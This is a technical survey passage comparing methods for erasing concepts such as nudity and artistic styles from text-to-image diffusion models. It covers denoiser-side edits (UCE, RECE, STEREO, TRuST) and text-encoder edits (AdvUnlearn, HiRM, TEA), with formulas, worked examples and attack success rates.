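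## How unlearning is made robust through the denoiser alone

Schioppa and colleagues tested their models only with users who ask for a concept openly. Attackers try harder to recover a concept, and several groups have tried to stop them without changing the text encoder. In many of these groups' methods, the defender unlearns the concept, then searches for inputs that still produce it and unlearns those too.

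### Redirecting a concept with a formula

The search was first meant to repair an earlier method, UCE, introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023). UCE replaces the key and value matrices of cross-attention in a single calculation, without training.

The defender draws up a list $E$ of embeddings to erase and a list $P$ of embeddings to preserve. Each embedding $e_i$ on the first list gets a harmless stand-in $e_i^*$. For an artist's name this can be the embedding of "art", and for nudity the embedding of an empty prompt. The new matrix should give $e_i$ the output that the old matrix gave $e_i^*$, and it should treat everything else as before. Write $W$ for either matrix, applied to an embedding written as a column:

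$$\min_W \sum_{i \in E}\|We_i - W^{\text{old}}e_i^*\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\sum_{j \in P}\|We_j - W^{\text{old}}e_j\|_2^2 + \lambda_2\|W - W^{\text{old}}\|_F^2.$$

This is a least-squares problem, so setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

$$W = W^{\text{old}}\Big(\sum_{i\in E} e_i^*e_i^{\top} + \lambda_1\sum_{j\in P} e_je_j^{\top} + \lambda_2 I\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in E} e_ie_i^{\top} + \lambda_1\sum_{j\in P} e_je_j^{\top} + \lambda_2 I\Big)^{-1}.$$

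Later papers added the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The original formula corresponds to $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0$.

UCE takes less than a minute and can erase many concepts at once. With 100 artists erased, FID rose only from 14.49 to 15.09, but with 500 it reached 72.40. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes UCE as a baseline because it needs no retraining and applies to any model with linear cross-attention projections. *Empty SPACE* (2026) extends the formula to an iterative version that produces a sparse matrix.

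The weakness of UCE is that it redirects only what the defender lists. A small invented example shows this. Let each embedding have three numbers, and let the matrix turn it into two: the amount of the unwanted concept and the amount of harmless content. The embedding $e = (1,0,0)$ belongs to the word that names the concept. The embedding $u = (0,1,0)$ belongs to some other phrase that also produces the concept, but the defender doesn't know about it. The embedding $h = (0,0,1)$ is harmless and serves both as the stand-in for $e$ and as the only item on the list to preserve. With $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0.1$, the formula gives

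$$W^{\text{old}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{\text{new}} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.09&1&0\\0.91&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns are the outputs for $e$, $u$ and $h$. The named concept now gives $(0.09, 0.91)$, which is almost entirely harmless, but $u$ still gives $(1, 0)$.

The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. With one concept to erase and nothing listed for preservation, the output for any other embedding $u$ changes by

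$$W^{\text{new}}u - W^{\text{old}}u = \frac{e^{\top}u}{\|e\|_2^2 + \lambda_2}\;W^{\text{old}}(e^* - e).$$

The change is proportional to the overlap $e^{\top}u$ between the two embeddings. If they are at right angles, as in the example, nothing changes. Real embeddings usually overlap partly, so erasing one phrase weakens related phrases but may not remove them.

### Finding what the first edit missed

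A defender could add more phrases to the list by hand, but would have to think of them all. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, calculate the missing entry instead. Their method, RECE, starts with a UCE edit and then looks for the embedding $e'$ that makes the edited matrices behave most like the original ones did for the concept:

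$$\min_{e'} \sum_l \|W_l^{\text{new}}e' - W_l^{\text{old}}e\|_2^2 + \lambda\|e'\|_2^2,$$

where $l$ runs over all key and value matrices in the denoiser. This too has an exact solution:

$$e' = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_l W_l^{\text{new}\top}W_l^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_l W_l^{\text{new}\top}W_l^{\text{old}}\Big)e.$$

When Gong and colleagues gave this embedding to a UCE model that no longer responded to the word "nudity", the model produced nude images again. RECE therefore erases $e'$ with the UCE formula, calculates a new $e'$ for the resulting model, and repeats.

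In the three-number example with $\lambda = 0.1$, the solution is $e' \approx (0.05, 0.91, -0.04)$. This is almost the same as $u$, although $u$ was not an input to the method. The table shows the outputs after erasing $e'$ as well.

| Embedding | Original | After UCE | After one round of RECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e$, on the list | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0.91) | (0.04, 0.96) |
| $u$, not on the list | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.11, 0.98) |
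| $h$, harmless | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.02, 0.98) |

The harmless embedding also changes slightly. In a real model such changes add up, and without the penalty $\lambda\|e'\|_2^2$ RECE damaged unrelated images badly. The penalty keeps $e'$ short, and erasing a shorter vector changes the matrices less. If $e' = 0$, they don't change at all. Stopping early also helps. In a five-round run on nudity, the embeddings from the first three rounds still produced nude images and the last two did not, so erasing the last two would only have harmed the model.

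RECE changes 2.23% of the denoiser's weights and takes 3.4 seconds on an ordinary graphics card, compared with about an hour for ESD. On the I2P prompts, the nudity detector found 646 exposed body parts in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. RECE also resisted attacks better than UCE, but the improvement was smaller when the attacker had access to the model. For Ring-A-Bell, which builds prompts without access to the model, the ASR fell from 33.1% with UCE to 13.4% with RECE. For UnlearnDiff, which uses the model's gradients, it fell only from 79.6% to 65.5%.

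RECE searches for embeddings that imitate the *word* for a concept, so it may miss forms of the concept that the word rarely produces. In 60 images that the original model made from the prompt "nudity", the detector found 89 female body parts and one male. RECE reduced detections of female nudity on I2P from 204 to 8, but detections of male nudity only from 56 to 10. Gong and colleagues attribute this difference to the same bias toward female bodies in the derived embeddings.

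### Search first, then erase

RECE's search uses only the key and value matrices. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) searches with the whole denoiser and separates the search from the final unlearning.

The first stage alternates between two steps. In one, the defender trains the U-Net away from the concept with a loss similar to ESD's, using a frozen copy of the current model as the teacher. In the other, the defender fixes the U-Net and looks for a new input that brings the concept back. This step uses textual inversion, a technique that adds an invented token to the vocabulary and learns a vector $v$ for it. Write $e(v)$ for the text embedding of a prompt that contains the new token. At round $i$ the search solves

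$$v_i^* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{G},\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta_i}(z_t, e(v), t)\right\|_2^2\right],$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is a set of images of the concept that the original model generated, and $z_t$ is a noisy version of an image $x$ from that set. This is the ordinary denoising loss, but the weights stay fixed and the vector does the learning. The next round of unlearning covers the new token too. After $K$ rounds the defender has the original concept phrase and $K$ learned substitutes.

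By then the U-Net resists attacks well but has become much worse at other images, because every round has changed it further. Srivatsan and colleagues discard it and keep only the list of substitutes. The second stage returns to the original model and trains it once. The training target combines several directions of the kind used in classifier-free guidance:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t) + \sum_j \eta_j\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,e_j,t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)\right].$$

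The weight $\eta_j$ is negative for the concept and its substitutes, and positive for "anchor" concepts that the model should keep. Srivatsan and colleagues also tried a simpler list of synonyms. It removed churches from ordinary images, but a learned embedding brought them back.

### A fixed encoder still allows adversarial training

RECE and STEREO are forms of adversarial training, in which a defender repeatedly attacks the model and trains it to resist. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write the general scheme as two alternating problems:

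$$e_{\text{adv}} \leftarrow \arg\min_{e}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(e;\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{era}}(\theta;e_{\text{adv}}).$$

The search can run over prompts, token vectors at the encoder's input, or finished text embeddings. The weights $\theta$ trained on its results can belong to the encoder or the denoiser. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023), an early example on the denoiser side, combines adversarial prompts with a small added network that does the erasing. *R.A.C.E* (2024) builds the search into ESD.

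Schioppa and colleagues therefore didn't have to give up adversarial training when they fixed the encoder. A search over token vectors, like STEREO's, must run the encoder and pass gradients through it but doesn't change its weights. A search over text embeddings doesn't need the encoder, so a developer who has stored the embeddings for the concept and its stand-in could run RECE on any denoiser with ordinary cross-attention.

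Another advantage of searching over embeddings is that every prompt becomes a text embedding, so a denoiser that resisted all text embeddings would also resist all prompts. However, no practical search covers every embedding, and some of those it finds may not correspond to any prompt. Training the denoiser to resist those can reduce image quality without making the model safer against an attacker who can only enter prompts.

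Thorough searches also take a lot of computation. Yin and colleagues tested how much a lighter search misses, using ESD models that had only partly unlearned Van Gogh's style, nudity or churches. All the searches took ten steps. When the search drew ten noise samples at each step, images from the resulting embeddings matched the concept with an average CLIP score of 26.2. The score fell to 25.0 with a single new sample at each step and to 23.8 with the same sample throughout. RACE uses the lightest of these searches, so its training may overlook embeddings that an attacker could find with a more thorough one.

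### How the earlier methods hold up

All of these methods except Yin and colleagues' method date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger tests have since appeared. In *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) used several of them to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then ran three attacks. One attack supplies a learned embedding, UnlearnDiff uses gradients to choose prompts, and Ring-A-Bell chooses prompts without access to the model. The last row is their own method, PARSE.

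| Method | ASR, learned embedding | ASR, prompts with gradients | ASR, prompts without access | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 84.9% | 82.2% | 89.9% | 14.2 |
| UCE | 71.2% | 70.9% | 34.2% | 14.6 |
| RECE | 46.8% | 54.0% | 8.7% | 14.9 |
| RACE | 84.0% | 32.2% | 11.4% | 20.4 |
| STEREO | 5.4% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 16.7 |
| PARSE | 3.4% | 5.4% | 2.7% | 14.2 |

RECE resists all three attacks better than UCE but still fails about half the time against the two stronger ones. RACE resists prompt attacks much better than embedding attacks. STEREO is the only method from before 2025 in this table that resists all three attacks, though it worsens FID by about 2.5 points. STEREO's advantage is even larger for garbage trucks, where a learned embedding restored the truck in 92–93% of attempts with UCE, RECE and RACE, and in 9.8% with STEREO. *SuMa* (2025) also finds that STEREO resists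 the learned embedding but loses some image quality.

The first column favours STEREO and PARSE because its learned-embedding attack uses textual inversion, which both methods also use during training to find the embeddings they erase. Other kinds of attack can still succeed. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports bringing a concept back in a STEREO model through the starting noise.

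Test results for the older methods also vary between papers. Mansi and colleagues report that RECE does worse than UCE against UnlearnDiff (65.5% to 43.0%), whereas Gong and colleagues found the reverse. Both papers give the same 65.5% for RECE and the same Ring-A-Bell results for both methods, so Mansi and colleagues' table may combine figures from different test set-ups.

PARSE provides more direct evidence that the search itself helps. It collects directions that represent the concept in the value vectors of cross-attention, removes any overlap with concepts to keep, and projects the remaining directions out of the model. If $B$ is a matrix with these directions as orthonormal columns, every value vector $v$ becomes $(I - BB^{\top})v$. PARSE then runs up to five rounds in which it searches for a token that restores the concept and adds the token's direction to $B$ if enough of it is new.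 Without these rounds, attacks with the learned embedding succeeded in 24% of attempts and attacks with prompts chosen using gradients in 27%. With them, the rates were 3.4% and 5.4%. The search over embeddings therefore also protected the model against prompts, without any change to the encoder.

Saha and colleagues acknowledge that PARSE depends on how good its search is, and that working with single vocabulary items may not suit concepts that depend on context or a combination of words.

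### TRuST: weakening the weights that carry a concept

Mansi and colleagues introduced TRuST in November 2026. The method is designed to find the cross-attention weights that produce the concept and reduce their influence, without searching for adversarial inputs.

The paper tests TRuST against its static and adaptive adversaries. For the static adversary, who prepares prompts without knowing the deployed model, the tests are the I2P prompts, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, which alters prompts and input images using a substitute model. I2P is an odd choice for an attack. Mansi and colleagues say a language model wrote its prompts to disguise the concept, but Gong and colleagues say the prompts come from images that real users generated.

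The adaptive adversary has full knowledge of the model but acts only through prompts. Mansi and colleagues consider such knowledge realistic because a model may become public through an open release, reverse engineering, a security breach or an insider. Two attacks, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk (also called UnlearnDiff), represent this adversary. P4D compares the unlearned model's noise predictions with those of an unprotected model, while UnlearnDiffAtk uses only the unlearned model. Both are general-purpose attacks that do not exploit how TRuST selects weights, so they test TRuST against a weaker adversary than the definition allows.

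TRuST first generates an image $I_c$ from a prompt $c$ that names the concept, and calculates the CLIP score between the two. It then takes the gradient of this score with respect to every weight $\theta_i$ in the query, key and value matrices. A large gradient means that changing the weight would noticeably change how well the image shows the concept. The mask $m$ marks the weights whose gradients stand out:

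$$m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \left|\dfrac{\partial\,\mathrm{CLIPScore}(I_c,c)}{\partial\theta_i}\right| > \mu + \xi\sigma,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gradient sizes, and $\xi$ is 2 in the experiments. Mansi and colleagues call the selected weights "concept neurons". They report only 15 at $\xi = 2$, which is surprisingly few for matrices with so many weights, so the count may refer to larger units, such as attention heads.

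Switching these neurons off is not enough. Setting 23 neurons to zero removed Van Gogh's style but also made unrelated images worse. When 14 were set to zero for "dog", the model still drew dogs. Mansi and colleagues conclude that information about dogs is spread across the network.

TRuST therefore trains the selected weights and recalculates the mask at every step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, m(\theta)\odot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L},$$

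where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\odot$ means that each weight's update is multiplied by its entry in the mask. The recalculation matters because the set of important weights changes as training proceeds. SalUn chooses its weights only once, from errors in the noise prediction. When Mansi and colleagues gave SalUn a new mask at every step, it needed 900 steps instead of 1,300 and did less damage to related concepts, but took six hours instead of two. TRuST needs 60 or 100 steps, depending on the loss, and finishes in less than an hour. The CLIP score thus seems to account for more of the speed than the changing mask does.

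The defender can choose between two losses. The first, the Concept Influence Penalty (CIP), counts the selected weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CIP}} = \beta\sum_i m_i + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{prev}}.$$

The second, Concept Sensitivity Reduction (CSR), makes the noise prediction for the concept less sensitive to the weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CSR}} = \beta\log\left|\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(z_t,e_c,t)}{\partial\theta}\right| + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{prev}}.$$

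In both, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{prev}}$ is the ordinary denoising loss on images of concepts to preserve. Without it, removing the concept of dogs also damaged the concept of cats. CSR uses a logarithm because the gradients are around $10^{-11}$, too small to train on directly.

As written, the first term of CIP gives the optimiser no direction, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves the count unchanged and so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The implementation presumably uses a smooth substitute, but the paper does not describe one. CSR avoids this problem but has to differentiate a gradient, which raises peak memory on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 13.6 GB to 50 GB.

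The paper is also inconsistent about which loss is stricter. The main text calls CIP "hard" unlearning and CSR "soft", and recommends CSR for combinations such as a child drinking alcohol, where the model should still draw children and drinks separately. The appendix calls CSR's effect "draconian" and recommends it where removal must be strict. In the paper's tests, both versions keep the two gradient-based prompt attacks below 2%.

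### If the text encoder is not robust

Mansi and colleagues do not define their assumption that the text encoder is "robust to perturbations". A natural reading is that a small change to a prompt causes only a small change in its embedding. Suppose that every attack prompt $p'$ has an embedding within distance $\delta$ of the concept's embedding $e_c$, and that the denoiser's prediction changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then

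$$\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\tau(p'),t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,e_c,t)\right\|_2 \le L\delta.$$

If $L\delta$ is small, whatever TRuST achieves at $e_c$ also holds approximately for the attack prompts. This would explain why the method can skip the adversarial search and use prompts that name the concept.

The assumption is doubtful for CLIP. ESD also trains the denoiser at $e_c$, yet prompts chosen with gradients brought nudity back in 73% of attempts. The unchanged encoder mapped those prompts to embeddings that ESD's training did not cover. Even a robust encoder would help only with prompts close to the ones used in unlearning, and an attacker can use completely different words.

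If the assumption is false, an attack prompt may land far from $e_c$, like $u$ in the three-number example. Other weights may produce the concept there, and TRuST's mask would not select them because TRuST computes it only from gradients for prompts that name the concept. CSR likewise reduces sensitivity at $e_c$ but does not guarantee a reduction elsewhere.

The algorithm doesn't use the assumption at any step, and the measured success rates remain valid without it because the attack prompts passed through the ordinary encoder. These rates suggest that TRuST's changes reach well beyond $e_c$. Without the assumption, however, we would lose the reason to expect similar results for untested prompts.

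A defender could make up for some of this by adding a search like RECE's or STEREO's and computing the mask and loss for the embeddings it finds as well as for $e_c$. Mansi and colleagues do not test this combination, and none of their five attacks supplies an embedding directly.

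## The case for updating the text encoder

The reasoning behind TRuST depends on the text encoder being robust, and CLIP's does not seem to be. A defender who is allowed to change the encoder can try to make it robust. Researchers who favour this approach argue that every prompt passes through the encoder, that the encoder is smaller than the denoiser in older models, and that concepts occupy a smaller part of it. They also hope to reuse one changed encoder in several image generators.

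### Every prompt passes through the encoder

Call a text embedding dangerous if the denoiser turns it into an image of the unwanted concept, and write $\mathcal{Z}_c$ for the set of all dangerous embeddings. A prompt attack succeeds only if the encoder maps the attacker's prompt into this set. Denoiser-side unlearning tries to shrink the set. Encoder-side unlearning leaves it alone and replaces $\tau$ with an encoder $\tau'$ such that

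$$\tau'(p) \notin \mathcal{Z}_c \quad \text{for every prompt } p.$$

An encoder that met this condition would stop every prompt attack, even though the denoiser could still generate the concept. The condition does not cover embeddings that no prompt produces. A company that runs the model on its own servers and accepts only text can ignore those embeddings, so it can reasonably intervene at the encoder.

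RECE and STEREO search for the embeddings that ESD misses and unlearn them. A defender who updates the text encoder can instead change which embeddings prompts map to. Neither approach can check every prompt, so both depend on how well the training generalises.

Another advantage of leaving the denoiser unchanged is that if the new encoder gives an ordinary prompt the same embedding as before, the model generates the same image from the same starting noise. In practice, the embeddings of ordinary prompts change slightly, but the defender can measure the change without generating images.

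### Where causal tracing finds concepts

Most encoder-side papers also cite an experiment on where a model processes concepts. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied causal tracing to Stable Diffusion. The technique compares three runs from the same caption, for example one that asks for a house in the style of Van Gogh:

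1. In the clean run, the model generates the image normally.
2. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the vectors of the words "Van Gogh", and the style disappears.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but copy the output of one layer from the clean run. If the style comes back, they count that layer as causal.

They repeated the last run for each layer with objects, styles, colours and actions, and used the CLIP score to judge whether the image once again matched its caption.

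The causal layers in the U-Net were scattered and differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. In the 12-block text encoder, the researchers found only one causal state for all four attributes, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject. They used this result to build Diff-QuickFix, which changes one matrix in the encoder's first block with a closed-form calculation. The edit takes less than a second and makes "Van Gogh", for instance, behave like "painting".

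The experiment is better evidence about where the model processes a request for a concept than about where it stores the concept's appearance. The experiment added noise to the word's vector, so a layer that restores the image must carry the information that word supplied. The denoiser still has to turn that information into visual features such as brushstrokes.

Tracing also doesn't reliably predict where an edit will work. In tracing experiments, most cross-attention layers in the U-Net were not causal, yet UCE and RECE remove concepts by editing only the key and value matrices in those layers.

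The single causal state does not appear in every model. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on newer systems and found the state in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has one CLIP encoder, but not in SD-XL, which has two, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. Their results suggest that the state arises only when a model uses a CLIP encoder by itself.

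The same paper weakens the contrast with the denoiser. The researchers gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers the embedding of a prompt without the artist's name, while the other layers received the original embedding. In SD-XL, changing the input to three of the 70 cross-attention layers was enough to control style, and changing five was enough to control objects. Concepts in a denoiser can therefore look scattered or concentrated, depending on the search method. DeepFloyd again differed, because the layers that mattered varied by prompt.

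### AdvUnlearn step by step

Zhang and colleagues' AdvUnlearn combines the ESD loss with adversarial training, and they tried it on both the U-Net and the text encoder. In the encoder version, the U-Net keeps its original weights $\theta^*$ and only the encoder's weights $\phi$ change. Let $c$ be the phrase that names the concept, $\tau$ the original encoder and $\tau_\phi$ the encoder being trained. Each of the 1,000 training rounds has two stages.

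The inner stage looks for an attack on the current encoder. It puts an invented token in front of the concept phrase, starts from a random vector $\delta$ for this token, and adjusts the vector over 30 steps:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\tau_\phi(\delta \oplus c),t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\tau(c),t)\right\|_2^2\right],$$

where $\delta \oplus c$ is the phrase with the token in front. A low value means that the attack makes the new encoder steer the denoiser as the original one did for the concept. As in STEREO's search, the vector need not match any real word.

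The outer stage then updates the encoder once to resist this attack:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ESD}}(\phi;\,\delta^* \oplus c) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{p \in \mathcal{R}}\left[\left\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\tau_\phi(p),t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\tau(p),t)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

The first term is the usual ESD loss with the attack in place of the plain phrase. The second works like Schioppa and colleagues' integrity loss, applied to a set $\mathcal{R}$ of 243 harmless prompts of the form "a photo of" followed by an object. In each round, the method draws five of these prompts at random.

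The choice of harmless prompts strongly affects robustness to attack. Zhang and colleagues had a language model discard prompts that might lead to nudity. Without this filter, the ASR of a gradient-based prompt attack rose from 21.13% to 38.03%, presumably because preserving the model's behavior on some of those prompts also preserved part of the concept. The weight $\gamma$ balances removal against image quality. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 improved the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300 but also raised the ASR from 13.18% to 36.63%. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.3 for nudity.

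The inner search is slow because each step runs the denoiser and backpropagates through it. One round took 78.57 seconds on an NVIDIA A6000, or almost 22 hours for the full run. A faster version with a single search step takes 12.13 seconds per round and has an ASR of 28.87%.

### The same method on the denoiser and on the encoder

AdvUnlearn can train either the text encoder or the U-Net, so it allows a fairly direct comparison of the two. The models in the table below all come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, with nudity as the concept, and face the same attack.

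| Method | Part trained | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial search | denoiser | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn (search and preservation) | denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn (search and preservation) | text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

When AdvUnlearn updates the denoiser, the adversarial search makes the model more robust but damages its images, and the preservation term then removes most of the added robustness. Updating the text encoder instead gives about the same FID with an ASR roughly a third as high. This is the paper's best evidence for choosing the encoder, because the two versions have similar image quality.

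AdvUnlearn's robustness may not come from its adversarial search, because plain ESD applied to the text encoder resists the attack even better. AdvUnlearn trades some of that robustness for better image quality. The comparison does not include an encoder trained with the preservation term but without the search, so we can't tell how much the search adds.

FID also misses part of the damage because it does not measure how well images match their prompts. Images generated with the AdvUnlearn encoder look realistic, but their CLIP score, which does measure this match, is 0.290, compared with 0.311 for the original model and 0.302 for ESD applied to the denoiser.

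The result for the denoiser may be due more to this recipe than to a limit of training the denoiser. STEREO, which changes only the denoiser, did far better in Saha and colleagues' tests.

### One encoder in several models

Many models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.4 use the same kind of text encoder. Zhang and colleagues put the encoder they had trained with version 1.4 into three of these models without further training. Two of the three, DreamShaper and Protogen, are versions that hobbyists adapted to their own tastes.

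| Model | ASR, original encoder | ASR, AdvUnlearn encoder | FID, original encoder | FID, AdvUnlearn encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 21.13% | 16.70 | 19.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 16.86 | 19.27 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 23.01 | 27.40 |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 20.63 | 24.47 |

The encoder works as well in version 1.5 as in the closely related version 1.4. In DreamShaper, however, the attack still succeeds in three out of five attempts. Zhang and colleagues describe the encoder as still effective there, which seems to overstate the result. The encoder is probably weaker in DreamShaper because AdvUnlearn's loss depends on the noise predictions of one denoiser. An embedding that is harmless with that denoiser may still be dangerous in a model with different weights.

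### HiRM: change the first block, aim at the last

If the causal tracing results are right, a defender should be able to remove a concept by changing only the encoder's first block. AdvUnlearn partly supports this. Training the first layer alone was enough for artistic styles and objects. For nudity, Zhang and colleagues found that training only the first few layers did not make the model resist attacks well enough, and that robustness improved as they trained more layers.

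HiRM, the method in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, trains only the encoder's first block, even for nudity, but computes its loss from the output of the last block. The researchers argue that early layers hold features that many concepts share, and that the encoder combines these into a specific meaning only later. Forcing the first block's output toward a new target therefore damages unrelated prompts. With the target at the last block, training can search for a small change in the first block whose effect on the concept grows through the later blocks.

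Let $h_t$ be the last block's output for token $t$ of a prompt that names the concept, and $T$ the number of tokens. The simpler version, HiRM-R, pushes each $h_t$ toward a random direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HiRM\text{-}R}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|h_t - k\,\hat r_t\right\|_2^2.$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is a random vector of length 1, and $k$ is a scaling factor, set to 500. The gradient passes through all the blocks, but only the first block's weights change. HiRM-S replaces the random vector with a meaningful one, which for an artist's style can be the output for "painting".

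Nudity has no obvious stand-in, so HiRM-S derives one by taking the difference between the outputs for matching prompts with and without nudity and subtracting it from the output for the concept. The attack Ring-A-Bell calculates its nudity vector in the same way, so HiRM-S's good scores against that attack are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. But HiRM-R, which does not use the vector, also did well against Ring-A-Bell.

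An ablation shows why the target's position matters. Every edited model in the next table differs from the original only in the encoder's first block. The middle column gives the share of images generated from a 931-prompt subset of I2P that contain nudity.

| Method | Images with nudity | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 24.81% | 0.310 |
| Diff-QuickFix | 7.09% | 0.273 |
| Random target at the first block | 0.75% | 0.187 |
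| Random target at the last block (HiRM-R) | 2.47% | 0.301 |

Setting the target at the first block removes the most nudity but ruins the model's ability to follow prompts. HiRM-R removes nearly as much, with little loss of that ability and without using a set of prompts to preserve.

AdvUnlearn's finding about early layers therefore does not apply to every method. Against 142 adversarial prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk, the ASR was 22.54% for HiRM-R and 19.01% for HiRM-S, close to the 21.13% for AdvUnlearn's fully trained encoder, although the original model was easier to attack in AdvUnlearn's tests. The two methods train the first block differently. AdvUnlearn's loss combines removal and preservation objectives, and a single block may not have enough freedom to satisfy both.

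The two papers' findings agree for styles and objects. On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 51 styles and 20 objects, Diff-QuickFix removed them about as reliably as HiRM. Nudity is harder to remove, perhaps because it depends on posture, clothing and context rather than on a single word.

HiRM never runs the denoiser during training, so it needs only 1.6 GB of memory. The six denoiser-side training methods in the same comparison need between 9.5 and 28.9 GB.

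### HiRM in FLUX and in customised models

FLUX.1-dev has two text encoders. CLIP supplies a single vector that summarises the prompt, and T5 supplies a vector for each token. The HiRM experiments replace only the CLIP encoder, without training anything on FLUX.

The table gives attack success rates for nudity. Ring-A-Bell has three sets of prompts of different lengths, so its column shows a range. CA trains the denoiser to replace the concept with a more general one, and EraseAnything is a denoiser-side method made for FLUX.

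| Method on FLUX.1-dev | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 87–88% | 25.4% | 0.308 |
| HiRM-R | 38–44% | 9.7% | 0.308 |
| ESD | 33–41% | 7.1% | 0.307 |
| CA | 6–12% | 3.2% | 0.302 |
| EraseAnything | 24–29% | 6.6% | 0.305 |
| ESD and HiRM-R | 4–13% | 3.3% | 0.306 |
| CA and HiRM-R | 2–3% | 4.4% | 0.302 |
| EraseAnything and HiRM-R | 1–3% | 2.5% | 0.305 |

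HiRM-R halves the success of Ring-A-Bell and does almost as well as ESD, which the researchers trained on FLUX itself. HiRM-R is still a weak defence on its own, probably because the unmodified T5 encoder passes on much of the request. Diff-QuickFix transferred worse, with Ring-A-Bell success rates of 52–64%.

The last three rows are more useful to a defender. Adding HiRM-R to a denoiser-side method made the model much more robust to Ring-A-Bell and barely lowered the CLIP score. With CA, however, the ASR of MMA-Diffusion rose slightly. This experiment suggests that a company that controls the whole pipeline should update both the text encoder and the denoiser.

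The paper also tests models customised with LoRA, a small set of extra weights that users add to change a model's output. The researchers put the HiRM encoder into a Stable Diffusion model with a LoRA meant to make images more attractive. In the examples, a dog disappeared from a picture while the park behind it stayed, and prompts for cats still produced cats. The paper gives only example images for this test, so it is hard to judge how reliably the method works on customised models.

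HiRM does less well when a defender combines several edits. The researchers trained a separate edit for each of six styles and averaged the edits into one encoder. The combined encoder removed the six styles in 88.33% of cases, but accuracy for other styles fell to 65.56%. They blame the simple averaging and expect better merging methods to help.

### TEA: training against a discriminator

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) aims to make the encoder's embeddings of prompts that contain the concept indistinguishable from those of harmless prompts, while avoiding both the denoiser and the search for attacks. If the denoiser receives the same kind of embedding in both cases, it has no basis for drawing the concept. The paper also turns this intuition into a formal bound.

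Each training example pairs a prompt containing the concept with a harmless counterpart, called an anchor. For nudity, a language model wrote 50 prompts with the concept and five anchors for each, which gives 250 pairs. For example, a prompt for a nude ballet dancer is paired with one for a ballet dancer in a leotard.

A second small network, the discriminator $D$, looks at one token vector at a time and estimates the probability that it comes from a concept prompt. Let $h_t^c$ be the encoder's output for token $t$ of a concept prompt and $h_t^a$ its output for token $t$ of an anchor. With averages taken over the tokens, the discriminator minimises

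$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\log D(h_t^c)\right] - \mathbb{E}_t\left[\log\left(1 - D(h_t^a)\right)\right].$$

The encoder then takes a step in the opposite direction. It minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\log\left(1 - D(h_t^c)\right)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pres}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[1 - \cos\left(h_t^a,\,h_t^{a,\mathrm{orig}}\right)\right].$$

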